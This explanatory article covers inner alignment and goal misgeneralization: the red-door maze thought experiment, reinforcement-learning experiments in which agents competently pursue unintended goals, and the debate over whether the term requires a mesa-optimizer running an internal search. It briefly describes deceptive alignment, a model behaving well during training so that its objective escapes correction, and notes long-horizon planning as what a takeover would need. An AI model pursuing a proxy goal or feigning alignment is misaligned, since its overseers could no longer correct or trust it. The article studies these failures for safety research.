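# Does inner alignment failure require a misaligned internal search?

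## Training rewards and what a trained model pursues

In AI safety research, inner alignment is the match between the objective used to train a machine learning model and the objective the trained model pursues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term in an analysis of trained models that themselves search for good plans. Other researchers have since applied it to any model that does well in training but competently does the wrong thing in a new setting. Researchers disagree about whether the term should cover this wider class, and their dispute is hard to follow without some idea of what training determines about a model and what it leaves open.

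### How training selects a model

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a move in a game. Its behavior depends on numbers called parameters. Programmers define a score for behavior, called the base objective, and run an algorithm that sets the parameters by adjusting them in small steps to improve the score. In reinforcement learning, where most of the experiments on this question take place, the score comes from a reward, a number R(s, a, s′) that depends on the situation s before an action, the action a, and the situation s′ after it. The network supplies a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. The algorithm adjusts the policy to achieve a high expected return, which is the average of the sum of γᵗR over the steps t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards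 count for less.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes about the smallest case that shows all of this. A network with 4.8 million parameters receives a picture of an 8-by-8 maze and moves up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal object, such as a red cross, earns a reward of +1, and every other step earns -0.1. The parameters start out random, so the first moves are close to random. Over 3 million steps, the training algorithm makes moves that turned out well more likely and other moves less likely. By the end, the network moves to the red cross even in new mazes.

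The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's parameters, but nothing in this procedure writes the reward into the network. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training ends, the model's output no longer depends on the base objective (here, the reward). If Brown and Young had changed the reward for the red cross to −1 after training and left the parameters alone, their agent would have walked to the cross exactly as before.

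The training mazes are only a sample of the situations a model may meet. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations met in training and those met afterwards. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) lists ordinary causes of such shifts for robots, including people who get in the way, unsuitable materials, and wear and tear. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a cow detector trained on pictures of cows in grassy fields, which may rely on the grass and then miss a cow standing on sand. The penalty for wrong labels was sound and would have covered that mistake too, but no such picture came up in training. A training signal therefore consists of a scoring rule and a set of situations, and the rule has no effect on situations left out of that set.

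### The red-door maze

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an imagined agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The reward is:

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise.

A different function fits the same mazes equally well:

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise.

As long as the doors are the only red things, the two functions return the same number whatever the agent does. They can return different numbers when there are blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

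| What the agent reaches | "Reach a door" | "Reach something red" |
|---|---|---|
| A red door (training) | 1 | 1 |
| No door (training) | 0 | 0 |
| A blue door (afterwards) | 1 | 0 |
| A red object that is not a door (afterwards) | 0 | 1 |

An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things collect identical rewards throughout training, so the rewards cannot determine which one the algorithm produces. More training in the same mazes would not change this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution. Which objective the agent learns must then depend on something other than the rewards, such as the network's design or its random starting parameters.

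In mazes with blue doors and red objects, the trained agent may behave in one of three ways. If it reliably walks to the blue door, both its skill and the right goal have carried over. If it reliably walks to the red objects, its skill has carried over but serves the wrong goal. It may also fail to generalize at all and wander without reaching anything, a possibility acknowledged in a footnote to the 2019 paper. The two failures can be distinguished by the agent's behavior but not by its reward, since an agent that walks to a red bucket and one stuck in a corner both score 0. The difference matters, according to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), because an incompetent agent can cause accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad situations.

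The red-door maze was a thought experiment, but Langosco and colleagues trained agents in similar mazes. The agents were rewarded for reaching a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, so the agents had to follow either the color or the shape. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, they usually went to the gem, doing so 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those where the path to the gem led through the red line. Whether this is a wrong goal depends on whether the designers wanted lines and not gems, which nothing in the training mazes settled.

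Langosco and colleagues had seen the preference for yellow in repeated training runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. Most agents still chose a yellow gem over a red line. But when the line was green, many chose the line and others the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the particular mazes. The split seems to arise because yellow on a screen is red plus green, so a network can detect a yellow line through its red channel or its green channel, and which one it comes to use is arbitrary. That does not fully explain the agents' choices, since an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for about 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line, a weaker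 relationship than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected.

So "it pursues yellow things" was an observer's description of agents that had learned something stranger. The same caution applies to saying that the imagined agent "pursues red things". In the literature, a system's behavioral objective is the goal an observer infers from its behavior, and more than one goal usually fits that behavior.

The gloss can still predict behavior well. Brown and Young trained agents on objects with one color and one shape, then offered them pairs of objects and counted which one they reached first. Training had never included such a choice, yet a single ranking of the objects for each agent correctly predicted about 90% of the clear preferences not used to fit it. In these networks shape usually mattered more than color, the reverse of the yellow-gem result, though an agent trained on red crosses mainly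 chose crosses while one trained on red diamonds mainly chose red objects. Brown and Young used one network design and one training algorithm, with a single seed per agent, so the ranking of shape over color is weak evidence about other systems. The more interesting finding is that the agents formed consistent preferences without any reward for them.

A single agent can also show more than one of the outcomes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network from Langosco and colleagues that learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right part of the maze during training. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network goes to the top right corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

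*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding a few blue doors to the training mazes can fail to fix the problem. Suppose one training maze in a thousand has a blue door and a red decoy. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that always heads for red falls at most a thousandth short of the best possible average return. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible policy, so such an agent can pass as good enough. The theorem does not predict how often this will happen. Experiments by Langosco and colleagues had mixed results. In CoinRun, a video game where the agent must reach a coin that normally lies at the far end of the level, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the cheese maze, agents kept relying on location until the region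 where the cheese could appear was quite large.

### Inner and outer alignment

The red-door agent fails even though its reward is, by assumption, exactly what its builders wanted. This is a failure of inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained model pursues the base objective. Outer alignment concerns whether the base objective matches what people want. Suppose the builders wanted the agent to leave the building, and some of the doors open onto closets. An agent that walks into a closet has done what the reward specifies, so the reward is at fault. Walking to a red fire bucket is an inner failure, because the reward doesn't specify it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws nearly the same distinction between "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation". Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at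 convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. A system can have both problems at once, and correcting the reward does not fix a model that has learned to pursue something else.

### Whether the wrong goal must belong to a search

An internal search is a process inside a model that compares candidate outputs, plans or actions and picks those that score well on some objective. Programmers deliberately build such searches into route planners, but a trained network might develop one without anybody programming it. The red-seeking agent might trace several routes through the maze, score each by whether it ends at something red, and take the best. It might equally rely on learned reactions, such as turning left when there is red on the left. In a simple maze, the two mechanisms could produce the same behavior.

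Hubinger and colleagues defined the inner alignment problem for agents that search, as a gap between the objective the search uses and the base objective. Evan Hubinger kept this definition in a 2020 post, *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*. In his terms, an agent that ends up at red buckets through reactions alone lacks objective robustness, because its behavioral objective no longer agrees with the base objective after a distribution shift. Inner alignment is only one part of that broader problem. In *Malign Generalization Without Internal Search*, Matthew Barnett argued against limiting the problem to agents that search. He imagined a lunar lander that fires its thrusters according to where the ground is red, and so steers competently into a red crater without any misaligned search.

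Papers still use the term "inner alignment" differently. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats inner alignment as the problem of a learned optimizer with a divergent objective, and goal misgeneralization as a separate source of problems. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) places inner alignment under goal misgeneralization, and frames it as the question of how to ensure that a model pursues the intended objective "rather than a correlated proxy learned during training".

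Part of this disagreement is about words. Two researchers could examine the red-seeking agent, find only reactions and no internal search, and agree on every detail of how it works, yet disagree about whether to call it an inner alignment failure. No further experiment on the agent could settle this, because they already agree about everything an experiment could reveal. They can still argue about which usage is clearer, more useful, or closer to the term's intended meaning in the 2019 paper.

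The other part of the disagreement is a factual question about how capable systems work. Replying to Barnett, Hubinger granted that simple agents such as the lander can look like cases where the abilities carry over and the objective does not. But he thought that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk seem to need optimization, though he remained "pretty uncertain about that". Barnett thought that an agent could become highly competent by following fixed top-level rules that call on very sophisticated subroutines, with the fault still in the rules. The 2019 paper is compatible with both views. In a footnote, it assumes that search gives a system enough structure for coherent objectives to be expected, but acknowledges that search may turn out to be neither necessary nor sufficient. If Hubinger is right, the narrow and broad usages cover the same dangerous systems, and the choice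 between them matters little. If he is wrong, a developer could check a model for misaligned searches, correctly find none, and still release a system that competently does the wrong thing.

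## The definition that requires a misaligned search

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that runs an internal search whose objective is explicitly represented inside the system. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer, and its mesa-objective is the criterion its search uses. ("Mesa" is Greek for "below". The model's search runs one level below the training algorithm, which itself searches through possible parameter settings.) Inner alignment fails when the mesa-objective differs from the base objective.

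### The parts of the definition

Training must have produced the search. A footnote in the 2019 paper mentions TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent whose designers built in a search over future states, and suggests that a network without this feature might learn a similar algorithm. The objective of that learned search would be whatever criterion the training algorithm had found that led to good scores, rather than one that a person wrote. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network that runs the search, not to a smaller agent inside it.

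The model also has to compare options. The red-seeking maze agent qualifies if it weighs several routes but not if it relies on learned reactions, though some cases fall between the two.

The objective has to be explicitly represented. Something inside the network must stand for "this route ends at something red", and the search must use it to rank the routes. It isn't enough for the agent's choices to happen to favor red things.

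Finally, the mesa-objective has to differ from the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if the two objectives agree on past training data but not robustly on data it might meet later. An agent that searches for red things is therefore already misaligned during training, when every door is red and it collects the full reward, even though its bad behavior comes later.

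All of this concerns the algorithm a system runs, which could differ between two agents that make identical moves in every maze. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably without searching for ways to do so. The optimizer is the designer, who searched through possible designs and found one that works. Hubinger and colleagues say much the same of image classifiers, which training has optimized for low error but which generally do not perform optimization themselves.

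They also draw an analogy with evolution, which they call evocative but do not expect to survive close scrutiny. Evolution selected both plants and humans for reproductive success. Plants mostly follow fixed heuristics, whereas human brains search for ways to get what people want, and most people do not want as many copies of their genes as possible. Deciding not to have children can therefore serve a person's own objective very well, even though it serves evolution's very badly.

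### Two kinds of objective

Hubinger and colleagues define a behavioral objective more precisely as the result of perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from behavior to a reward function that would explain it. Arguably every system has a behavioral objective in this sense. Even a bottle cap perfectly maximizes a function that equals 1 if the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. But this function is useless for prediction, because writing it down requires already knowing what the cap will do.

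A mesa-objective is part of the mechanism that produces an agent's behavior. Only mesa-optimizers have one, and an observer could be wrong about it. If the red-seeking agent searches, an observer who has seen only mazes with red doors may report that its objective is to reach doors. That would be a reasonable guess at its behavioral objective but wrong about its mesa-objective.

### Why search was chosen

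The main argument for the definition is that knowing a model's search objective lets researchers predict its behavior in new situations. If a researcher knows that an agent searches for routes that end at something red, she can predict that it will walk to a red bucket in a new maze, provided that it searches well enough. If she knows only that the agent has many learned reactions, she has to work through them to find out where it will go. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its mesa-objective after a distribution shift because it computes its behavior from that objective. Hubinger later described the paper's position as cautious: it may not make sense to say that trained models in general have objectives, but it certainly makes sense to say so of a model that searches.

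In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger added an argument about predicting what training will produce. Training scores cannot distinguish a model that searches from one that uses a collection of heuristics if both behave identically in training. Which one training produces depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to arrive at some models, such as simpler ones, rather than others that score equally well. This bias acts on models' internals, so estimating how likely training is to produce an optimizer requires saying what an optimizer looks like inside. Filan objected that training mostly selects on behavior, so a behavioral definition might make prediction easier. Hubinger agreed about how training selects, but replied that only internals can distinguish models with the same training behavior.

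That reply is a good reason to define categories by mechanism, but not to choose search as the mechanism, because a definition based on some other internal feature would serve the purpose equally well. The choice of search has to rest on the first argument, that search gives a model a coherent objective, and the footnote in the 2019 paper leaves that assumption open. Search may not be sufficient for a coherent objective. A model could search in every maze but rank routes by a criterion that changes with the color of the walls, and then no single objective would predict where it goes. Search isn't obviously necessary either, since learned reactions might add up to a steady pursuit of red things in every maze anyone tries. The same footnote describes the underlying worry as optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and the definition includes search because search is the expected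 source of that coherence.

### The definitions of 2020

By 2020, researchers were using "inner alignment" both for the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective and for any case where a model's capabilities generalize but its objective does not. Hubinger wrote *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* to give each idea its own name, and called the broader one "objective robustness."

| Term | Definition |
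|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic |
| Intent alignment | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioral objective is impact aligned with humans |
| Outer alignment | Every model that performs optimally on the objective function, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned |
| Objective robustness | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioral objective is impact aligned with the base objective |
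| Capability robustness | The agent performs well on its behavioral objective even outside the training distribution |
| Inner alignment | The optimal policy for a mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective is impact aligned with the base objective |

The "optimal policy" for an objective is what an agent would do if it pursued that objective without ever making a mistake. Hubinger uses the phrase to separate what an agent aims at from how skilled it is. He arranged the terms so that solving the smaller problems solves the larger ones:

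inner alignment → objective robustness

outer alignment and objective robustness → intent alignment

intent alignment and capability robustness → impact alignment

The first step assumes that a mesa-optimizer's behavioral objective should match its mesa-objective, so if the mesa-objective is aligned with the base objective, the behavioral objective is too. In the second step, outer alignment ensures that the base objective captures what people care about, and objective robustness ensures that the agent's behavior aims at the base objective, so the behavior aims at what people care about. The third step adds the skill to do this in unfamiliar situations.

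The first implication does not hold in reverse. The maze agents are a counterexample if the base objective is "reach a door" and the new mazes contain blue doors and red buckets.

| Agent in the new mazes | Inner aligned? | Objective robust? | Capability robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for doors and reaches them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searches for doors but gets lost | Yes | Yes | No |
| Searches for red things and reaches them | No | No | Yes |
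| Has learned reactions that lead it to doors | Does not apply | Yes | Yes |
| Has learned reactions that lead it to red things | Does not apply | No | Yes |

Under Hubinger's definition, the agents that rely on reactions are neither inner aligned nor inner misaligned. The definition compares a mesa-objective with a base objective, and these agents have no mesa-objective.

The classification of deceptive alignment also depends on whether the model searches. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training so that training will not change its objective. Hubinger classifies this under inner alignment because he assumes that deception requires a mesa-optimizer. Without that assumption, he classifies it under objective robustness.

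A co-author of the 2019 paper asked in the comments whether "mesa-optimizer" meant a literal search or something looser. The co-author also asked what Hubinger would call a bag of heuristics that systematically leads to unusual states scoring badly on the base objective. Hubinger answered that he meant "something mechanistically implementing search". He said he probably wouldn't count the bag of heuristics unless the heuristics guided a planning process. He was unsure about humans, but thought they probably qualify, though not as central examples.

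### The case for a narrow term

In a discussion shortly before the 2020 post, Hubinger said that the 2019 definition only makes sense for a model that is a mesa-optimizer. A more general definition, he said, could ask whether the trained model behaves well according to the base objective. In hindsight, he thought he and his co-authors should probably have kept "inner alignment" for the general idea and coined something like "mesa-alignment" for the specific one.

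Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, preferred the narrow usage. He pointed out that the general definition would also cover every failure of capability. For example, an agent that gets lost on its way to the door behaves badly by the base objective, but few people would call this an alignment problem. Hubinger replied that one could probably exclude such cases without mentioning search, but that doing so was much trickier, which had been a major reason for the restrictive definition. So the definition required a search partly for convenience, because this cleanly separated wrong aims from poor skills and nobody had a good alternative at the time.

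Others have defended the narrow term on its merits, arguing that a specific definition makes it easier to tell whether a proposal solves the stated problem. Suppose a developer designs networks that cannot run a search. On the search-based definition, this would rule out inner alignment failures completely. Hubinger and colleagues mention preventing mesa-optimizers as an alternative to aligning them. On a broad definition, the proposal would leave the problem partly unsolved, because the agent with the bad reactions would still walk to the bucket. But both answers are clear, so the argument supports using exact terms, whether narrow or broad. An exact broad term would work as well, if someone can supply one despite the difficulty of inferring an objective from behavior.

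A second argument is that using "inner" to also cover models without an inner optimizer may give readers the unfounded impression that inner optimizers are the main problem. This seems right, but it is equally a reason to rename the broad problem, as Hubinger did.

### Whether the two objectives can be compared

A more technical complaint is that the definition compares things of different types. *An Observation About Hubinger et al.'s Framework for Learned Optimization* points out that the base objective scores whole models, because training uses it to choose among them, while the mesa-objective scores the options that one model considers, such as routes through a maze. The post concludes that there is no general way to say the two "agree", and that robust alignment in the 2019 paper's sense may be impossible.

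The post allows that someone might define a comparison for a particular class of base objectives, and one of the replies to it sketches how. Let x be a task, such as a particular maze, and let m(x) be the output of model m on that task, such as the path it takes. Suppose that the base objective f is an average of scores for single outputs:

f(m) = the average over tasks x of u(x, m(x))

In the red-door maze, u is 1 for a path that ends at a door and 0 for any other path. Suppose also that the model's search gives each internal option σ a score g(x, σ), and that each option leads to a definite output. The mesa-objective then assigns a score to every output o that some option leads to:

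u_m(x, o) = the highest g(x, σ) among the options σ that lead to o

Both u and u_m now score an output on a given task, so they are comparable. For the agent that searches for red things, they match in every training maze and differ in mazes with blue doors, which is what "pseudo-aligned" was supposed to mean. The first assumption is easy to satisfy because, as the reply notes, stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, evaluates models by their outputs on a sample of tasks.

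The reply proposes measuring the distance between u and u_m, but doubling every value of u_m changes that distance without changing any of the agent's choices. The definition in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* avoids this problem because it refers to the optimal policy for the mesa-objective, which doubling does not change. However, that definition is incomplete, as *An Observation* also points out, because it requires the policy to be "impact aligned with the base objective", and Hubinger had explained impact alignment only as a relation between an agent and humans.

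The 2020 definition, naturally read, requires only that the policy do nothing terrible by the standard of the base objective, which makes it more lenient than the 2019 definition. Suppose an agent searches for the nearest door when the reward treats all doors alike. Its mesa-objective differs from the base objective, but no builder would mind. The agent would pass the 2020 test, but it would seem to count as a failure under the 2019 wording, which refers to eliminating the gap between the two objectives.

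### Kosoy's and Demski's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on mathematical theories of agents, reviewed *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* and found its definitions confusing. She wanted mathematical notation and at least a very simple model in which the concepts were precise. She could not see how a mesa-objective differs from any other objective, because the glossary linked from the post describes it only as the objective of a mesa-optimizer. The 2019 paper answers this complaint by defining a mesa-objective as the criterion a search uses and a behavioral objective as one that an observer infers.

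Her objection to capability robustness is harder to answer. An agent has this property if it performs "well" outside the training distribution, but Hubinger does not say how well, or under what conditions. The no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning imply that no agent can do very well in every possible situation, so the definition needs to limit the situations it covers. Kosoy also offers a counterexample to the third implication, in which a well-meaning and competent AI researcher unwittingly builds an AI system that causes a catastrophe. The researcher's behavior shows a good objective, so she is intent aligned, but her impact is terrible. Hubinger's scheme therefore implies that she lacks capability robustness, and Kosoy does not see in what sense she lacks it.

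One can reply that the researcher performed very badly by her own objective, because she did not want a catastrophe. This preserves the implication but makes it nearly true by definition. Any disaster caused by a well-meaning agent now counts as proof that the agent was not capability robust, however skilled it was by ordinary standards. The scheme can still sort failures, but it gives no independent way to check for capability robustness before something goes wrong.

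Abram Demski has criticized the definitions in several posts. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), he complained that most work on inner alignment had been informal or semi-formal, which had led to misconceptions. In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021), he objected to defining intent alignment through the behavioral objective. An observer infers that objective from what the system does, so the definition makes "intent" a fact about the system's impact.

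The table above lists the agent that gets lost on its way to the door as objective robust but not capability robust. An observer who sees it end up in the same corner every time might decide instead that its objective was to reach that corner. Under that description, the agent is perfectly capable but has the wrong objective. Behavior alone may not settle which description is right, but if the agent searches, its mesa-objective does.

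Demski therefore proposed defining intent alignment by the mesa-objective and replacing capability robustness with "inner robustness", meaning that the agent still performs well on its mesa-objective after a distribution shift. Inner and outer alignment together would then imply intent alignment directly, which is what beginners tend to expect.

However, the new scheme applies only to models that have a mesa-objective. Demski regretted that it leaves out objective robustness, which he considers an important subgoal. One researcher, who did not expect mesa-optimizers to appear in practice, replied asking for a notion of intent that also covers messier goals, such as competing internal heuristics. Demski's proposal thus repairs the definitions for agents that search but loses the 2020 scheme's coverage of agents that don't. His post also reveals an assumption behind Hubinger's scheme. Anyone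 who relies on inner alignment to secure good behavior assumes that the most important catastrophes would be intentional, meaning they would come from a misaligned objective.

Edouard Harris also questioned the scheme, because he did not regard objective robustness and inner alignment as separate concepts. If one treats the human designer as the base optimizer, then what Hubinger calls intent alignment is inner alignment between the designer and the agent, and the same relation also holds between the agent and any optimizer it produces. Hubinger accepted this as a valid view but found it unhelpful to think of a model as a subagent of the training algorithm, which is not trying to do anything.

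Demski makes the most direct argument against requiring a search in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. He distinguishes "mesa-searchers", which run an internal optimization algorithm, from "mesa-controllers", a wider class that includes any trained model that effectively steers toward an objective, whether by search, thermostat-like rules or memorized strategies. He argues that if a searcher and a controller are equally effective, they are equally concerning, because the consequences are the same. If controllers that don't search are less dangerous, they are an easier case of the problem, which is no reason to exclude them from its definition.

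Ngo replied that "mesa-controller" seemed to mean little more than "capable model". Demski partly agreed and narrowed the term to models that are not entirely myopic, which excludes a system that answers each question without steering the world in any direction. Demski's argument shows that safety research has to deal with dangerous controllers, but not that this work must be called "inner alignment", since the 2020 scheme already lists a controller's failures under objective robustness.

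*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* also contains an argument that comes close to supporting the 2019 definition. Demski suggests that when a model has no explicitly represented objective, one bad habit learned in training gives little reason to expect a second that pushes in the same direction. A model that systematically pursued a wrong goal would then have to represent that goal somewhere. Demski does not think this argument is strong enough to replace his broader category. The argument also concerns only the explicit objective, whereas the 2019 definition requires search as well. He thinks a model could plan without searching by combining knowledge of a goal with knowledge of the world. He adds that "search" is itself extremely ambiguous, with no obvious line between a search and a memorized strategy.

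## What counts as an internal search

The 2019 definition requires an optimizer to search through options and rank them by an objective explicitly represented inside it. A chess program plainly does both. It is harder to say whether a trained network does, or even whether people do, although Hubinger and colleagues used people as their main example.

Some familiar systems meet one requirement but not the other. Most of them are not trained networks, but training could produce a network that works the same way.

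| System | Does it search through options? | Does it have an explicit objective? |
|---|---|---|
| A table that stores a move for every maze | No | No |
| A plant | No | No |
| A thermostat | No | Yes, the target temperature |
| A missile that steers by a formula | No | Yes, reaching its target |
| A network that takes the highest of its output scores | Only trivially | Not necessarily |
| A chess program that looks ahead | Yes | Yes |
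| A person | Sometimes | Disputed |

### From stored answers to tree search

A lookup table that stored the results of a search could make exactly the same moves as the search, but in practice it would be much larger than the search program. If each of the 64 cells in an 8-by-8 maze can be wall or floor, there are 2⁶⁴ layouts, about 18 billion billion, and the table needs an entry for each. A program that explores the maze cell by cell visits at most 64 cells.

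In general, a table for inputs of n bits needs 2ⁿ entries. Kosoy pointed out to Demski that the number of parts a circuit needs to run a search depends on how many steps the search takes, and is usually far smaller than 2ⁿ. Demski concluded that the smallest circuit would store answers only where the search takes longer than exponential time. So a network that handles new mazes well is very unlikely to be a lookup table. If it doesn't search, it must have compressed its answers into rules, such as turning left when there is red on the left.

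A thermostat compares the current temperature with a desired one and switches the heating on or off. It has an explicit target but doesn't compare alternative actions. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* uses this example to argue that training might favor networks that represent a desired outcome without favoring networks that search. A guided missile can also keep a simple model of where its target is. If it calculates its steering from a formula, it has a goal and a model of the world, but it has no mesa-objective because it doesn't compare plans.

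Networks that choose among actions usually give each action a score, and often the system takes the highest. Barnett described such a network that collects keys in a maze. It follows the wall until a key comes into view and then heads for the key, and its only selection is picking the highest-scoring of four moves. Examples from Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this last step is not enough to count as search, and that what matters is how a system computes its scores. They say that classifiers in general do not optimize, even though an image classifier also picks its highest-scoring label. They do count TreeQN, which computes its scores by looking ahead through a tree of future states.

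A chess program meets both requirements, but it usually cannot calculate whether a move wins, so it ranks moves with a rough evaluation of the positions they lead to. If that evaluation counts pieces, the search's criterion is closer to "have more pieces a few moves from now" than to "win". Demski expects a learned search to contain similar stand-ins for its objective. In the discussion of *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he suggested that an inner search might be too inefficient to be worthwhile without intermediate values to guide it.

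### Selection and control

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* (2019) in response to the work on mesa-optimizers, to separate two things that people call optimization. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on how good it is, and try again before settling on one. A control process gets a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies one path, and every turn changes which paths remain open. *Control vs Selection* adds that someone who could teleport to any point and back could find the same target by selection, trying one place after another.

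Optimization is easier to measure in a selection process than in a controller. The selection process's options and objective are given, so an observer can compare its final choice with one picked at random. For a controller, the observer has to decide what else might have happened, and may also have to infer the objective from its behavior.

The 2019 definition covers selection but not control. Demski did not claim that this was the wrong distinction, but he thought that systems start to resemble agents somewhere before the chess program. A plant has no apparent stored target, yet it achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings.

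Selection and control also occur inside one another. A chess program controls a real game, in which it cannot take back a move, by selecting among imagined moves. A clever search has to decide which option to evaluate next, and because each evaluation uses computing time, that decision is a small control problem.

Demski tried several ways of drawing a sharp line between selection and control and found a difficulty with each. One criterion is that selection has perfect feedback about every option. But stochastic gradient descent, which counts as selection, works with noisy feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer still selects nothing. Another criterion is that in selection, trying one option does not change the value of the others. This is also true for a gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed odds, which Demski regards as a control problem because every pull costs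 or wins real money. A third is that only the end result matters in selection, whereas every step matters in control. Natural selection is a counterexample, since every step seems to matter in it. He ended by wondering whether selection and control are two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system.

Hubinger and colleagues treat being an optimizer as a fact about a system's internal structure. This view would be in trouble if being an optimizer depended on how someone chose to analyze the system, but that doubt mostly affects unclear cases. When a chess program evaluates thirty moves and plays one, the other twenty-nine evaluations also took place in its memory, however anyone analyzes it.

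*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) argues that a search space exists objectively only in a model. Evolution samples a tiny part of the possible DNA sequences, and only an observer thinks of the rest as options. A chess program models the game, and the moves it rejects are options in that model. One reasonable test of an internal search is therefore whether the network itself represents options that it doesn't take. The red-seeking maze agent passes if it represents a route to the left before going right, but not if only the person watching thinks of that route.

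A system can pass this test without being competent. One reader of *Selection vs Control* pointed out that a system may search its model and still achieve nothing in the world if the model is wrong.

In 2020, Demski applied the distinction to trained models, calling the two kinds mesa-search and mesa-control. He was discussing a claim that some reinforcement learning agents had developed their own learning algorithms, because they kept improving at a task after their parameters had stopped changing. Given slot machines with unknown odds, such an agent tries several and then settles on the best. Demski took one commenter, Nevan Wichers, to be saying that none of this was evidence of search, since the agent might only be following simple rules about which machines had paid out. Another commenter thought the behavior no more remarkable than a Pong-playing network that moves the paddle according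 to where the ball is. Both replies explain the behavior without assuming that the agent compares plans, so improvement after training is not enough by itself to show that an agent is a mesa-searcher.

### Where searching becomes calculating

*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* lists several methods that lie between trying every option and remembering the answer. A small problem shows how similar these methods are. Suppose a system has to find the number x between 0 and 16 that maximizes f(x) = 10x − x². The function's slope, 10 − 2x, is positive below the peak and negative above it.

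| Method | What it does | Values of x it tries |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Calculates f for every whole number and keeps the best | 17 |
| Binary search | Checks the slope at 8, 4, 6 and 5, halving the range each time | 4 |
| Newton's method | Starts at any x and moves to x + (10 − 2x)/2, which equals 5 | 1, then the answer |
| Calculus | Solves 10 − 2x = 0 | None |
| Lookup table | Returns the stored answer, 5 | None |

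Brute force is clearly a search and the lookup table clearly isn't. Newton's method is harder to classify. It looks like a search because it normally repeats its step until the answer stops changing, but for this function it reaches 5 in one step from any starting point, and that step is the same calculation as solving the equation.

If the function changes to 12x − x², whose peak is at 6, the first four methods find the new peak once they receive the new function, but the lookup table still returns 5. Hubinger and colleagues cared about search because they expected it to keep a system directed at its objective in new situations. In this problem, calculus does that without trying any options, because it uses the objective to work out its answer. This suggests that having an explicit objective matters more than searching.

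A strict reading of "search" may also exclude the training algorithm itself. Hubinger and colleagues call learning algorithms optimizers because they search through possible parameters. But gradient descent calculates a slope at the current parameters, takes a step, and repeats, without comparing alternatives. One researcher remarked that standard learning algorithms don't seem like search, though they have a clear objective and fit the framework well enough. Demski firmly classifies gradient descent as selection. A definition of "search" loose enough to cover gradient descent must also cover Newton's method, so it can't require a system to compare complete plans.

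Trained networks may not contain anything as tidy as the methods in the table. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* questions the initial picture of a model running a tree search, its own gradient descent, or some other mathematically clean procedure. It suggests that the ability to plan over long periods raises the danger most, because a model that can optimize only over short periods probably could not carry out a takeover.

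### Do humans qualify?

In their evolutionary analogy, Hubinger and colleagues treat humans as optimizers with an objective function stored in the brain. Barnett argued that humans clearly do not fit their definition of an optimizer. When the brain makes a decision, he wrote, it usually considers three or four alternatives at most, so heuristics have done most of the selecting before any comparison begins. He also saw little reason to think that the brain compares even those few against an explicit objective. If he is right, the paper's best example of a mesa-optimizer does not meet the paper's own definition.

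Wei Dai replied that the September 11 attackers must have searched for plans that served their aim, and asked for examples of people who were highly dangerous without doing so. Barnett granted that someone who lists possible actions and their costs in a spreadsheet and picks the cheapest is searching, and that terrorist organizations may deliberate in much this way. He had been thinking of more typical behavior, such as walking around, looking for food, talking and working. The two largely agreed about the planners but disagreed about whether a fairly small amount of planning is enough to classify the whole person as a searcher.

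Dai also argued that counting decisions understates the role of deliberate choice, because deliberate choice continually trains the heuristics. An example from another discussion, of someone learning a puzzle game, shows how this might happen. At first she tries moves at random and backs out of dead ends. With practice she recognizes solutions earlier, sometimes as soon as a level starts. When the levels get harder, her intuition fails and she goes back to trial and error. Some of her quick reactions therefore come from earlier searches. But she does her trial and error on the board, and it would count as internal search only if she did it in her head.

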